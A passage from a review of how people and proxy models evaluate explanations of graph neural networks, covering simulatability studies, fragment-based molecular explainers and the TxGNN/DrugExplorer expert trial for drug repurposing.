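- How important was the piece missing from the second counterfactual?
- How far would you accept the probabilities if the model had computed them from the explanation instead of the full graph?

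After excluding one person who gave the same response to every question, Liu and colleagues had ten participants and 100 answers to each question. Acceptance was much higher for explanations with high simulatability (t = −6.4 for low against high). Simulatability also interacted strongly with counterfactual relevance (p < 0.00001). High counterfactual relevance raised acceptance further when simulatability was high, but when simulatability was low, acceptance was mixed regardless of counterfactual relevance. Liu and colleagues call high simulatability a prerequisite for acceptance, which is a little too strong, because some explanations with low simulatability still got a 4 or a 5. Participants also found a removed piece more convincing as a cause when its counterfactual relevance was high.

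The participants rated explanations and never predicted what the model would do. Even the ratings are hard to interpret, because a participant could judge how well an explanation reproduced the prediction by comparing two bar charts, without looking at the subgraph. The main result may therefore be only that people reject an explanation when a chart beside it shows that it leads to a different answer. That is a sensible response and a good reason to show such charts, since GNNExplainer's trimmed subgraphs often change the prediction, but it does not show that anyone could understand the subgraphs.

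The sample was also very small, with ten people giving a hundred answers about five papers. An ordinary analysis of variance or t-test assumes that the answers are independent, but these were not, so the tiny p-values overstate the certainty. How Liu and colleagues calculated the interaction is also unclear. Each case contained both a more and a less relevant counterfactual but had only one acceptance rating, and they do not explain how they assigned that rating to one level of relevance.

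### Can people tell whether a prediction is right?

In *A Human-Centric Evaluation Platform for Explainable Knowledge Graph Completion*, Xu, Ben Rim and colleagues (2024) argue against asking people to imitate a model, because AI is supposed to help people and complex models are becoming too hard to imitate without a lot of training. On their platform, EvaXKGC, people see a link that a model has predicted in a knowledge graph, along with existing links offered as the explanation. They then judge whether the prediction is correct and mark which existing links helped.

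Xu and colleagues first interviewed five people about predictions in a graph of family relationships. The interviewees looked for paths connecting the two people in the predicted link and considered explanations without one nonsensical. They usually found two or three links helpful and more than ten confusing.

The main test compared two explanation methods. Method A picks the existing links that most influenced the model, even if they do not connect the two people. Method B produces paths. Of the 30 people invited, 23 took part. After two practice questions, each participant judged 12 predictions, six explained by each method. Half of the 12 predictions were correct.

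| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35% | 83% |
| Links marked as helpful, per prediction | 0.55 | 1.64 |

The difference is large and based on answers that researchers can check. But the two methods explained different predictions, and with only six each, Method B may have had some easier ones. The study also had no group without explanations. Method A's 35% is below the 50% expected from random yes-or-no guesses, possibly because its explanations misled people or because unsure answers on the five-point scale counted as wrong.

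A path may also help because it can confirm a prediction on its own. If the model predicts that Ann is Carl's aunt, and the path shows that Ann is Ben's sister and Ben is Carl's father, anyone can see that the prediction is right, even if the model did not use the path. Xu and colleagues describe an example from Method A as faithful but unhelpful, so people's success at judging predictions does not show which method describes the model better. That matters a great deal to someone trying to find out when the model will fail, though it may not matter to someone who only needs to know whether to trust one prediction.

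### Neural networks in place of people

Because human trials are expensive, Teufel and colleagues replace the participants with neural networks. They train two "student" networks with the same architecture and starting weights. One learns only from graphs and their correct labels. The other also learns to reproduce an explanation for each graph, which gives every node and edge an importance score. Both then classify new graphs without explanations. Teufel and colleagues repeat this 25 times, subtract the first student's accuracy from the second's each time, and take the median difference.

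Their main test uses 5,000 artificial graphs with coloured nodes. Graphs in one class contain a red and yellow star, and those in the other contain a red and green ring. Every graph also contains a mainly blue pattern that is unrelated to its class. Each student trained on only 100 graphs, and the explanations marked exactly the right red pattern.

The median gain was 12 percentage points when the students were MEGAN networks, a type of GNN that produces explanations along with its predictions. With two student types based on another method, GNES, the gains were only 2 and 1 points and were not statistically significant. The explanations were perfect in all three cases, but the MEGAN students learned to reproduce them almost exactly, while the GNES students barely improved at this. A low score can therefore mean that the student is bad at learning from explanations, not that the explanations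 are bad. The gain also disappeared when the MEGAN students had 500 training graphs, because they were already about 98% accurate without explanations.

Teufel and colleagues then made the explanations worse in two ways. When they replaced importance scores with random numbers, the benefit faded, but even completely random explanations did no harm. When they marked the irrelevant blue pattern instead of the red one, a significant benefit remained with up to 20% misleading explanations. With 80% or more, the students did significantly worse than those without explanations. The researchers suggest that random noise has little effect because a network cannot learn to reproduce it, whereas a network can easily learn a consistent error.

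They also tested explanations of real molecules. They kept only mutagenic molecules with an NO2 group attached to a benzene ring and non-mutagenic molecules without one, so this group perfectly separated the classes. The students trained on ten molecules.

| Source of the explanations | Median gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The known NO2 pattern | 0.13 |
| MEGAN | 0.12 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.09 |
| Gradients | 0.07 |
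| Random | 0.01 |

All the gains were significant except the one for random explanations. MEGAN's explanations also helped students predict how well molecules dissolve in water. Marking carbon atoms as lowering solubility and oxygen and nitrogen atoms as raising it did not help significantly. Teufel and colleagues acknowledge that MEGAN may have had an advantage because the students were also MEGAN networks.

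These experiments show that some explanations contain information that can help a learner. But the students learned the correct labels rather than the predictions of the model being explained. The best explanations in the table came from chemists' knowledge and did not describe any model. If a model wrongly relied on the blue pattern, a faithful explainer would mark that pattern, and the students would do worse. Teufel and colleagues recognise this distinction and present their score as a complement to faithfulness.

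These student networks also differ greatly from people. A network receives the explanation as numbers attached to nodes and edges, so it doesn't have to trace lines in a drawing or work out what a highlighted triangle means. In the molecule test, the student went through the same ten examples 150 times. The harm from misleading explanations seems the result most likely to carry over to people. In the image experiments, the maps that made people worse at predicting the classifier's output were ones that consistently pointed to the wrong thing, much like the blue patterns.

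### Language models in place of people

Some researchers now replace the human participant with a language model, which can read written explanations. The language model receives examples of another model's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicts that model's output for new inputs. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that the language model often does well without using the explanations. They tested text classifiers rather than GNNs.

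The classifier got half of the test items wrong, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 0.5 at predicting the classifier's output. On several datasets, language models scored above 0.7 when given only the task and the class names. They had no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, so they must have guessed many of its mistakes. Adding explanations usually helped only a little. In one set of biographies, a method that described the concept "dentist" with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor" led to the same average score as one that used "Dentistry" and "teeth".

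One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the language model has to learn what each class means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that a useless explanation can then score well by simply naming the real class, for instance by associating "Class 0" with "surgeon". The one they wrote beat every genuine method based on concepts. They recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes, testing several language models, and always comparing explanations with a baseline like theirs.

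Explanations of GNNs could easily have the same problem. A language model that reads the abstract of a paper in Cora can often name the paper's topic without an explanation. *GraphNarrator* (2024), which uses a language model to write explanations of GNN predictions, reports an automatic simulatability score of about 0.95. Measuring how much the explanations contribute to a score like this requires comparing it with the simulator's score without them.

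### Controlled studies from 2025 and 2026

Very few recent studies compare people with and without an explanation, and the closest ones don't test subgraph explanations of a GNN. *CausalXRL* (2026) asked people to predict what would happen next in a strategy game, randomly assigning them to work with or without a causal model of the game-playing agent. *LLM4Trust* (2026) asked 20 volunteers how much one member of an online community trusts another, given a graph of who trusts whom. Every question appeared twice, once with a language model's explanation and once without. The correct answer was the actual level of trust, so the study tested how well people judged trust rather than how well they predicted a model's output.

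No controlled experiment yet appears to have tested whether people who learn from subgraph explanations can then predict a GNN's output. The closest is the earlier trial of TxGNN, a model that suggests existing drugs for other diseases, in which experts judged predictions with and without explanatory paths. In their 2026 tutorial, Khan and colleagues also describe the effect of explanations on what users think and do as an open question.

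Such an experiment would need far more people than most of these studies had. Before comparing graphs with text, Wang and colleagues calculated that they needed 171 participants across four groups to have a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. A study needs fewer people if each of them sees every condition, but the ten who rated Cora subgraphs were still too few to detect anything but large effects.

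## Why are explanations of molecule models easier to read, and how far?

Molecules are easier to read than many other subgraphs, partly because chemists share one way of drawing them, in which a benzene ring is always a hexagon. Most drug-like molecules also have only a few dozen atoms, and their parts have names. Chemists know what many of these parts do, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge about triangles of payment accounts. For example, a chemist who sees an oxygen and a hydrogen at the end of a chain recognises a hydroxyl group and knows that such groups usually help a molecule dissolve in water, while long carbon chains hinder it.

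These advantages apply to groups of atoms more than to single atoms. Medicinal chemists often improve a drug candidate by swapping one group for another. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner (2026), in *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction*, point out that a heat map ranking carbon atom 14 above carbon atom 12 gives these chemists little they can use.

### Half a ring and stray atoms

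Most explainers ignore chemical groups. GNNExplainer's objective, for example, does not favour a whole ring over four of its six bonds. *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) discusses a molecule that has several fused rings and a nitro group (NO2) on a ring, two features that chemists associate with mutations. SubgraphX marked only one of the rings, and GNNExplainer marked scattered bonds. The single ring is arguably more misleading than the scattered bonds, because it looks like a complete explanation. Plenty of harmless molecules contain a lone benzene ring, and a chemist who took the drawing literally would expect the model to flag all of them.

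Stray atoms also make fidelity harder to measure. Pajari's bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating GNN Explainer Faithfulness in Molecular Property Prediction Using Comprehensiveness and Sufficiency* (2024), cut out the atoms that an explainer had marked for a model that detects benzene rings. For one molecule, this gave a ring with a small group attached, plus a lone carbon from elsewhere. In other cases, the pieces often broke the rules of chemistry, so the model could not process them. The model was only 75% accurate, so the explainer may not be the only cause of these problems.

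### Cutting the molecule before scoring it

Fragment methods divide a molecule into pieces before scoring anything. They usually do this with BRICS, a set of sixteen rules for cutting bonds where a chemist could plausibly join two building blocks in a laboratory. BRICS divides the 26 atoms of the drug celecoxib into four fragments.

Wu and colleagues' own method, Substructure Mask Explanation (SME), uses such fragments to explain a model that has already been trained:

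1. Cut the molecule with BRICS, with a scheme that separates ring systems from side chains, or with a list of functional groups.
2. Hide one fragment and run the model on the rest.
3. Subtract that prediction from the prediction for the whole molecule. The difference is the fragment's contribution.

In a model of solubility, the contributions agreed with textbook chemistry. Hydroxyl groups raised the predicted solubility, while carbon groups lowered it, and larger ones lowered it more. Wu and colleagues also averaged each group's contribution over the whole dataset, then replaced the methyl group in one molecule with 17 other groups in turn. The averages ranked the model's new predictions well, with a correlation of 0.88. This is close to a test of simulatability, but no person tried to predict the model's output.

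Measuring a fragment's contribution by hiding it works badly when several fragments could each make the molecule toxic. One example contains a nitro group, an amino group and a quinone, all linked to mutations. The model still predicts toxicity with near certainty when any one of them is hidden, so the amino group's measured contribution was 0.003. In two other molecules, the plain ring scored higher than the toxic groups attached to it, because hiding the ring disabled all of them. Scoring combinations of fragments fixed this in every molecule that Wu and colleagues tested.

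### SEAL: a prediction that is a sum of fragments

Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025), in *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, avoid the subtraction by building the fragments into the model itself. Their model, SEAL, works like this:

1. An extended version of BRICS cuts the molecule. It also separates side chains from rings and splits off halogen atoms.
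2. The atoms exchange messages as in any GNN, but bonds inside a fragment have one set of weights and bonds between fragments have another.
3. The model adds up the atom vectors in each fragment, and a small neural network turns the result into one number, the fragment's contribution *c*.
4. The prediction is the sum of the contributions and a learned constant *b*:

prediction = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K + b

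Suppose a molecule consists of a benzene ring that contributes −1.5 and a hydroxyl group that contributes +0.9, and the constant is −1.0. The predicted solubility, on a logarithmic scale, is their sum, −1.6. A chemist can read off how much each piece contributed.

The sum is exact, but a fragment's contribution may partly reflect its neighbours, because messages can carry information between fragments, such as from the hydroxyl group into the ring. SEAL discourages this during training by penalising the weights between fragments. Musiał and colleagues chose the largest penalty that did not make predictions significantly worse. This was 2, the highest setting they tried, for a model that predicts which molecules block the enzyme CYP2C9, and 0.0001, the lowest setting above zero, for one that predicts solubility.

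SEAL costs some accuracy. Its average error on solubility was 0.47, compared with 0.41 for the best ordinary GNN.

SEAL's best fidelity score on hERG, a heart-safety dataset, comes from a different test than the scores it is compared with. Musiał and colleagues kept only the top-ranked 10% of atoms and counted how often the predicted class changed. It changed for 9% of molecules with SEAL and 49% with each of the six other methods. But for SEAL they deleted the other fragments' contributions directly, whereas for the rest they blanked out the atoms' features. When they blanked out features for SEAL as well, its figure was also 49%. They reasonably defend deleting contributions on the grounds that blanked-out molecules look like nothing in the training data. In the opposite test, removing the top 10% by blanking features, SEAL kept a smaller lead (56% against 47% for the next best).

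### Which explanations did chemists choose?

Musiał and colleagues also surveyed chemists, all with at least a master's degree in the subject, but do not report how many took part. Each of the 19 questions showed a randomly selected compound nine times, with different atoms in red each time, and asked which version best marked the atoms that increase its solubility.

One version came from SEAL, one from GNNExplainer and five from gradient-based methods. The remaining two were random baselines, one marking random atoms and the other random BRICS fragments. Every version had about half its atoms in red, and participants did not know which method had produced each version.

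SEAL got the most votes in 14 of the 19 questions. Musiał and colleagues also credit Deconvolution and Integrated Gradients with five wins and Input×Gradient with three. The wins add up to more than 19, perhaps because methods that marked the same atoms shared a win. GNNExplainer never won, and neither random baseline is among the winners.

The survey is decent evidence that chemists find SEAL's explanations more plausible. The random fragments were a sensible control, since someone who merely liked tidy groups might have picked them. But the survey did not include an ordinary explainer's atom scores summed over the same fragments, so chemists may have preferred SEAL mainly because it coloured whole groups.

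Lopes Almeida and Pöhner made that comparison, though without human judges. They gave ordinary GNNs a graph whose nodes were BRICS fragments, and compared the explanations with atom scores summed over fragments. For molecules that act on the enzyme BACE, they counted how often the top fragment contained a feature that chemists consider important for binding. The rate was 28% with the fragment graph and between 22% and 43% with summed atom scores, depending on whether positive and negative scores could cancel and whether large fragments got an advantage. Random choice would give 19%. Summing atom scores therefore involves some arbitrary decisions, but it is not clearly worse than using a fragment graph.

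The survey's question was also about chemistry rather than the model. Participants could answer without knowing what the model had predicted, and they would probably have preferred a different explanation to one that correctly showed a model's mistake.

### Scoring explanations against known answers

For most molecular properties, nobody knows exactly which atoms a model ought to use. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) avoids this problem by using 50,000 real molecules with labels that follow explicit rules. Three of the seven tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus and any halogen. Two more are to detect indole, a pair of fused rings, and any of the 480 structures on the PAINS list, which tend to give false positives in drug screening. The last two are to determine whether a molecule has more than four rings and whether it has a ring of more than six atoms.

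The rule determines which atoms belong in the explanation, but a model could use something else. To check this, Proszewska and colleagues replaced those atoms with carbon. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, fell from nearly 100 to 0 for boron and from 99 to 9 for indole. For PAINS it fell only from 94 to 40, so the model was also using other information there. They did not run this check on the ring tasks.

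They scored explainers in two ways. When the pattern is present, its atoms should rank above the others, and the score is the area under the ROC curve. When there is nothing to find, no atom should stand out, and the score is the share of such molecules in which no atom's importance is a statistical outlier. These are averages over the seven tasks:

| Explainer | Pattern present | Nothing to find |
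|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The gradient methods are good at finding a pattern but often highlight something when there is none. A chemist cannot tell from a single drawing whether the highlighted pattern is real.

The ring tasks were the hardest to explain. For ring counting, the explainers are clearly at fault, because the model was almost perfect. The model itself was weaker at detecting large rings. Musiał and colleagues tested SEAL on the same benchmark, which shares an author with SEAL. The table shows the scores when the pattern was present:

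| Task | SEAL | Best other explainer | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than four rings | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Ring of more than six atoms | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Indole | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| PAINS | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Boron | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

SEAL's success at ring counting is impressive, but a chemist would still have to guess the model's rule from the resulting drawing. The correct explanation covers all the ring atoms, which make up nearly two thirds of the molecule on average. Coloring every ring red suggests that the model responds to rings, but it doesn't show that the model requires at least five of them.

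SEAL also does poorly on molecules without phosphorus, where there should be no outlier among the scores. Its scores contained no outlier in only 16% of these molecules, compared with 67% for GNNExplainer.

### Where the cuts fall

SEAL did worse on boron because boron atoms often sit inside larger fragments that its rules do not split, so it highlights the whole fragment. Splitting an important structure can be worse than leaving a fragment too large.

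Lopes Almeida and Pöhner found that 52% of the 148 BACE test molecules contain hydroxyethylamine, a short chain that is the first feature a chemist would name. The BRICS rules cut through it every time, so no single fragment can show it. For another enzyme, PTR1, the rules left the best-known feature intact in 88% of the molecules that contain it, so how well they work depends on the problem. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner also checked the BACE explanations atom by atom, ignoring the fragment boundaries. The median score for separating the important atoms from the rest was 0.47, no better than chance.

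Fragments also help less when a property depends on the whole molecule. Whether a molecule crosses from the blood into the brain depends largely on its overall polarity and its affinity for fat. The best fragment-based model was less accurate at predicting this than the best atom-based one. About 13% of the molecules had no bond that BRICS could cut, so Lopes Almeida and Pöhner had to leave them out. Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer also ranked the fragments quite differently, with an average correlation of 0.27.

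### One molecule, several drawings

Chemists share a way of drawing molecules, but it sometimes allows more than one drawing of the same substance. An amino acid, for example, can be drawn with neutral COOH and NH2 groups, or with a proton moved from the COOH to the NH2, which leaves a negative and a positive charge. A chemist knows that both drawings represent the same substance, but a GNN receives two different graphs.

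Guidotti and Puglioli (2026), in *Aligning Molecular Graph Explanations with Chemical Identity via InChIfied Invariants*, compared explanations of such equivalent drawings. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two explanations rank the atoms in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median tau was 0.96 for one model of toxicity in clinical trials, and 0.78 and 0.68 for two models of activity against HIV. In the worst tenth of pairs for the second HIV model, tau was 0.35 or lower. The drawing also changed an HIV model's yes-or-no prediction for about a tenth of the molecules.

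Their solution builds on the International Chemical Identifier (InChI), a standard code designed to be the same for every drawing of a molecule. In ten steps that imitate the InChI procedure, their software disconnects metals, moves charges to standard positions and removes hydrogens that can shift between atoms. The GNN then uses features of the standardised molecule, so equivalent drawings get the same prediction and explanation. The atoms keep their original numbers, so the software can show the scores on the chemist's original drawing.

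In a test on a million structures from the public database PubChem, the new features were identical for 99.62% of equivalent pairs, compared with 0.35% for standard features. The 0.35% makes the problem look worse than it usually is, because Guidotti and Puglioli deliberately chose molecules with many alternative versions. Accuracy on the usual benchmarks stayed about the same.

If a model treats two drawings of the same molecule differently, two different explanations may both be faithful, so the model's input has to change, and a better explainer could not have solved this. Guidotti and Puglioli also stress that consistency is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can be the same for every drawing and still make no chemical sense.

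### What familiar groups can hide

Fragment methods increase the risk that chemists accept an explanation because it matches what they already believe, since these methods can highlight only chemically meaningful fragments. Suppose a quirk of the training data makes a model respond to a pair of atoms, one in a nitro group and the other in the ring beside it. A fragment method can attribute the prediction only to the nitro group, the ring or both. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that meaningless patterns may stay hidden in this way.

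Prior knowledge can also help readers spot a model's mistake. Chemists associate the isocyanate group with mutations, but SME showed that a model treated it as protective. Wu and colleagues found only nine molecules with the group in the training data, seven of them labeled non-toxic. The model also misclassified the one test molecule that contained it. The explanation would have scored poorly in a survey that rewarded agreement with chemists, even though it helped reveal the model's mistake.

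### Side effects that are not in the structure

Some effects of a drug do not depend on its structure alone, so no choice of atoms can explain them. Dietrich (2026), in *What Molecular Structure Cannot Tell Us*, examined 11 known side effects of aspirin and a GNN trained on Tox21, a collection of 12 laboratory tests for toxicity. The study distinguishes four reasons why such a model can fail:

- **The effect depends on the patient.** Reye's syndrome and allergic reactions are examples. Age, other infections or the dose can matter, and none of these is in the molecular graph.
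- **The data are missing.** Structure might predict tinnitus, but public databases lack the necessary measurements.
- **No test covers the mechanism.** Aspirin can cause stomach bleeding, but none of the 12 tests measures the process behind it.
- **The model uses the wrong part of the molecule.** Dietrich puts liver damage in this category.

Dietrich concludes that five of the 11 side effects could in principle be inferred from structure. That count is rough, because the results table lists effects on platelets both among these five and among the effects that no test covers, yet in the conclusion Dietrich attributes none of the 11 to missing tests. The study also covers only one drug and a model trained on 500 molecules.

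The model predicted that aspirin would be negative on all 12 tests. But aspirin is a salicylate, and salicylates are known to affect two of the processes tested. One of these effects is damage to mitochondria, which the carboxyl group (COOH) causes. GNNExplainer gave the atoms in that group only 0.65 times the average importance of the other atoms and emphasized the ring instead. Dietrich suggests that the model had learned from other toxic molecules to associate rings with this kind of damage. That is plausible, but GNNExplainer was explaining a "not toxic" prediction, so its emphasis on the ring does not show that the model treated the ring as a sign of toxicity.

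## Do paths through a knowledge graph help experts judge a prediction?

A drug's structure does not determine all of its effects, as the aspirin example showed. A medical knowledge graph adds information such as which proteins a drug acts on and which diseases involve those proteins. Its nodes have names, so people can read a path through it almost like a sentence. For example, the path ibuprofen – COX – arachidonic acid pathway – pain means that ibuprofen acts on the enzyme COX, which takes part in a series of chemical reactions involved in pain.

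The TxGNN trial tested paths like this one on medical experts. The task was drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, a GNN that ranks 7,957 drugs as possible treatments for each of 17,080 diseases. Its knowledge graph has 123,527 nodes and about eight million edges. The graph contains no approved treatment for 92% of the diseases. *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, describes DrugExplorer, the tool that displays the paths, and gives a fuller account of the experiment.

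### From edge scores to a chain

TxGNN uses an adapted version of an explainer called GraphMask. GNNExplainer learns a new mask for every prediction, whereas GraphMask trains small neural networks that can then score the edges for any drug and disease. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the method works like this:

1. For each edge in each round of message passing, a small network takes the messages of the two nodes and produces a score between 0 and 1. Each type of relation has its own network.
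2. If the score is 0.5 or lower, GraphMask blocks the message and puts a learned substitute in its place.
3. TxGNN makes its prediction again. Training adjusts the scoring networks so that they block as many messages as possible while the prediction stays close to the original.

In symbols, the message *m* becomes

m̂ = z·m + (1 − z)·b

where z is 1 for an edge that GraphMask keeps and 0 for one that it drops, and b is the substitute, which depends only on the type of relation and the round. Training starts with practically every edge kept. If it started by dropping edges at random, the predictions would change so much that training would mostly go into repairing them.

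The remaining edges form a subgraph, and the tool searches it for paths that connect the drug to the disease. Users can raise the threshold to see fewer paths. Suppose one path has edges with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and another has edges with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7. Both paths remain at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first remains at 0.65, because removing the 0.6 edge breaks the second.

Many paths can still be left, so DrugExplorer groups them by the types of node they pass through. The ibuprofen path belongs to the type drug – protein – pathway – disease, which researchers call a meta-path. A view called the MetaMatrix has a column for each drug and a row for each meta-path, and each cell gives the number of paths of that type. Clicking on a row opens it to show the individual paths. Here is a cut-down version for unipolar depression, with only two drugs and two proteins:

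| Path | Clozapine | Clomipramine |
|---|---|---|
| **disease – protein – drug** | **2** | **1** |
| depression – HTR7 – drug | 1 | |
| depression – HTR2C – drug | 1 | 1 |

Users can sort the drugs by predicted score or put similar drugs side by side, which is useful when choosing a few candidates from a long list. They can also hide any meta-path they find unconvincing.

Wang and colleagues suggest that clozapine may rank above clomipramine because of its extra link through HTR7. That is possible, but the counts are not votes. TxGNN computes a vector h for the disease and a vector d for the drug, each from the surrounding part of the graph, and combines them with a learned vector w for the relation "treats":

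p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = Σ hₖ·wₖ·dₖ

This calculation combines the information about the drug with the information about the disease only in the multiplication, and no step counts paths or follows one from end to end. One expert in the study found the paths confusing at first because they seemed to run from left to right. The expert preferred to consider the drug and the disease together and see where they met, which is closer to how the model works.

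### Three ways to show the same scores

The team's first prototype covered a single disease, COVID-19, and used GNNExplainer. *Interactive Visual Explanations for Deep Drug Repurposing* (2021), an early paper on the project, set the goal of explanations that reflect biological mechanisms and that people can interpret in the context of repurposing. For DrugExplorer, Wang and colleagues considered three formats:

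- **Nodes:** the most important neighbours of the drug and of the disease, without the connections between the two.
- **Subgraph:** a network drawing of the important nodes and edges around the drug and the disease.
- **Paths:** separate chains from one to the other.

They chose paths because an expert would explain a drug in much the same way, by describing what it does in the body and how that affects the disease. A subgraph may contain the same path, but the reader has to find it.

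Wang and colleagues then tested this choice. All three formats used GraphMask's scores, so the experiment compared ways of presenting an explanation rather than different explainers, which makes it unusually informative about readability.

### The experiment

The participants were five physicians, five clinical researchers and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. After a ten-minute tutorial, each judged 16 predictions that a particular drug could treat a particular disease. Twelve of the predictions were correct. Each participant saw four with paths, four with a subgraph, four with nodes and four with only the model's confidence score. The researchers randomised the order of the predictions and formats, and balanced it across participants so that no format would get all the easy cases.

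| Shown with the prediction | Share judged correctly | Confidence (1 to 5) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 0.792 | 3.54 | 58 |
| Subgraph | 0.667 | 3.17 | over 92 |
| Nodes | 0.542 | 2.69 | over 92 |
| Score only | 0.542 | 2.38 | 18 |

Huang and colleagues later reported the first and last rows as a pilot study of TxGNN's explanations. They describe the results as coming from 192 trials, with 12 people each judging 16 predictions. But the participants and figures match those of the 2022 study, in which the 192 trials covered four formats. Each row therefore represents 48 judgements, and the comparison between paths and no explanation uses 96. That works out to 38 correct judgements out of 48 with paths, 32 with subgraphs, 26 with nodes and 26 with the score alone.

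The improvements of 46% in accuracy and 49% in confidence that Huang and colleagues report are relative; accuracy rose by 25 percentage points. The p-values were 0.044 for accuracy, 0.004 for confidence and 0.0014 for time. Their test, Tukey's, accounts for comparing several conditions but not for measuring three outcomes. A simple correction multiplies each p-value by three. Confidence and time remain significant, but the p-value for accuracy rises to 0.13, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the accuracy result is promising but uncertain.

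With nodes, people took about five times as long as with only the score and were no more accurate, so slowing down alone does not explain why paths helped. Participants told Wang and colleagues that they judged a prediction mainly by looking for connections between the drug and the disease, which the node format leaves out. Two tried to find the connections themselves by looking for nodes on both lists, which one called extremely painful. Others used the nodes as background and filled in the connection from their own medical knowledge.

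The advantage of paths over subgraphs is less certain. Experts were significantly faster with paths, but their accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the two formats. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts could examine predictions and identify failures more effectively with paths than with the other formats, but in the comparison with subgraphs, the data support this only for speed.

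### Did people judge better or just agree more?

Twelve of the 16 predictions were correct, so someone who agreed with all of them would score 0.75. The experts scored 0.792 with paths, only two more correct judgements out of 48 than if they had always agreed. Paths may simply have made them more willing to agree.

The main text of both papers reports how often people judged correctly overall, but not how often they accepted correct drugs or rejected wrong ones. If each format got the same mix of cases, its 48 trials contained 36 correct predictions and 12 wrong ones. The table uses invented breakdowns of the real totals to show one way people could have reached 26 correct judgements with the score alone, and two very different ways they could have reached 38 with paths.

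| | Correct drugs accepted (of 36) | Wrong drugs rejected (of 12) | Total (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Paths, if people mainly agreed more | 35 | 3 | 38 |
| Paths, if people judged better | 28 | 10 | 38 |

Experts become worse at catching the model's mistakes in the second row, although their overall accuracy rises by 25 points, and much better at it in the third. Anyone deciding whether to give doctors such a tool would want to know which of these happened.

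The totals imply that people accepted at least as many correct drugs with paths as with the score alone, and almost certainly more. With the score alone, they were right only 26 times, so they accepted at most 26 of the 36 correct drugs. With paths, they were right 38 times, and at most 12 of those can be rejections of wrong drugs, so they accepted at least 26 correct ones. The two numbers could be equal only if people had accepted every wrong drug without paths and rejected every wrong drug with them. The totals don't show whether people got better or worse at rejecting wrong drugs.

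Some other results fit the idea that paths made people agree more. Without explanations, eight of the 12 participants disagreed or strongly disagreed with relying on the predictions (Huang and colleagues report 75%, but eight of 12 is 67%). With explanations, 11 found the predictions and explanations valuable. Participants were also significantly more confident about correct predictions when they had explanations, but the article reports no comparable result for wrong predictions.

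Wang and colleagues, however, saw no sign of blind trust. All the participants said they consulted their own knowledge first, and nine said they still checked the explanation when they already had an opinion. About five regarded a direct disease–protein–drug path as strong evidence. One said that a path linking the drug's protein to the disease's protein only because both occur in the same part of the body was "more like a correlation rather than a causation". People who make such distinctions may well be able to reject a bad prediction, but this evidence comes from interviews, and only the participants' answers on the wrong predictions could confirm it.

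A repeat of the study could settle the matter with fairly little effort by making half of the predictions wrong, as Xu and colleagues did in their test with family relationships, and reporting the results for correct and wrong predictions separately. It could also include a group that sees real paths from the knowledge graph, picked by someone who did not consult the model. A path can support a prediction even if the model did not use it, as with Ann and Carl. If the picked paths helped just as much, the benefit would come from looking up facts in the graph rather than from explaining the GNN.

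### What the experts wanted

Ten of the 12 participants also explored DrugExplorer freely for about 25 minutes, each with at least one disease they chose themselves. All of them said they had no trouble understanding the explanations. They were interested but cautious, and stressed that any prediction would still need further testing, such as clinical trials.

The most common request, made by five participants, was for more biomedical information about the nodes and edges. One of them, a pain specialist, called the explanations "useful but somehow abstract". Another said that a path through two proteins and a biological pathway could be strong evidence, but wanted to know what the protein does in the pathway. DrugExplorer could not show this because its knowledge graph records only the type of relation each edge represents, and not, for instance, where on a protein a drug binds. Some newer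 repurposing tools combine several kinds of evidence in one display, which may partly meet this request.

An example from the paper shows why the detail matters. DrugExplorer suggested the diabetes drug repaglinide for Alzheimer's disease, partly through this path:

repaglinide – CYP2C8 – ibuprofen – BCL2 – Alzheimer's disease

The tool labels the links between drugs and proteins "drug targets", and Wang and colleagues interpret the path to mean that repaglinide and ibuprofen share a target. But the shared protein, CYP2C8, is a liver enzyme that helps break down many drugs, including these two, and drugs broken down by the same enzyme need not have similar effects on the brain. A pharmacologist would probably notice this, but a reader who relied on the label could mistake the path for a shared mechanism. The tool also found a shorter path, through the protein PPARG, which does not have this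 problem.

Three participants said that the differences between the explanations and real biology could be confusing. For example, a thick line in the drawings means that an edge was important to the prediction, but it is easy to mistake for a strong biological effect.

Using the formats changed some people's opinions of them. During the tutorial, one participant found the subgraph "so much better than others". After judging the 16 predictions, the same person said the paths gave all the necessary information more directly and the subgraph was just more attractive. Two others also changed their minds, so preferences that people state before doing a task may not last.

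The pain specialist, who often prescribes drugs for unapproved uses, described how the tool might fit into practice. The first step would be to find candidate drugs whose explanations made biomedical sense, and the second to confirm the mechanism and rule out harmful effects. The doctor would then try the drug on patients for whom approved treatments had failed, and a clinical trial would follow if it seemed to work. A convincing path could therefore influence a patient's treatment before any trial.

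### Do the paths show what the model used?

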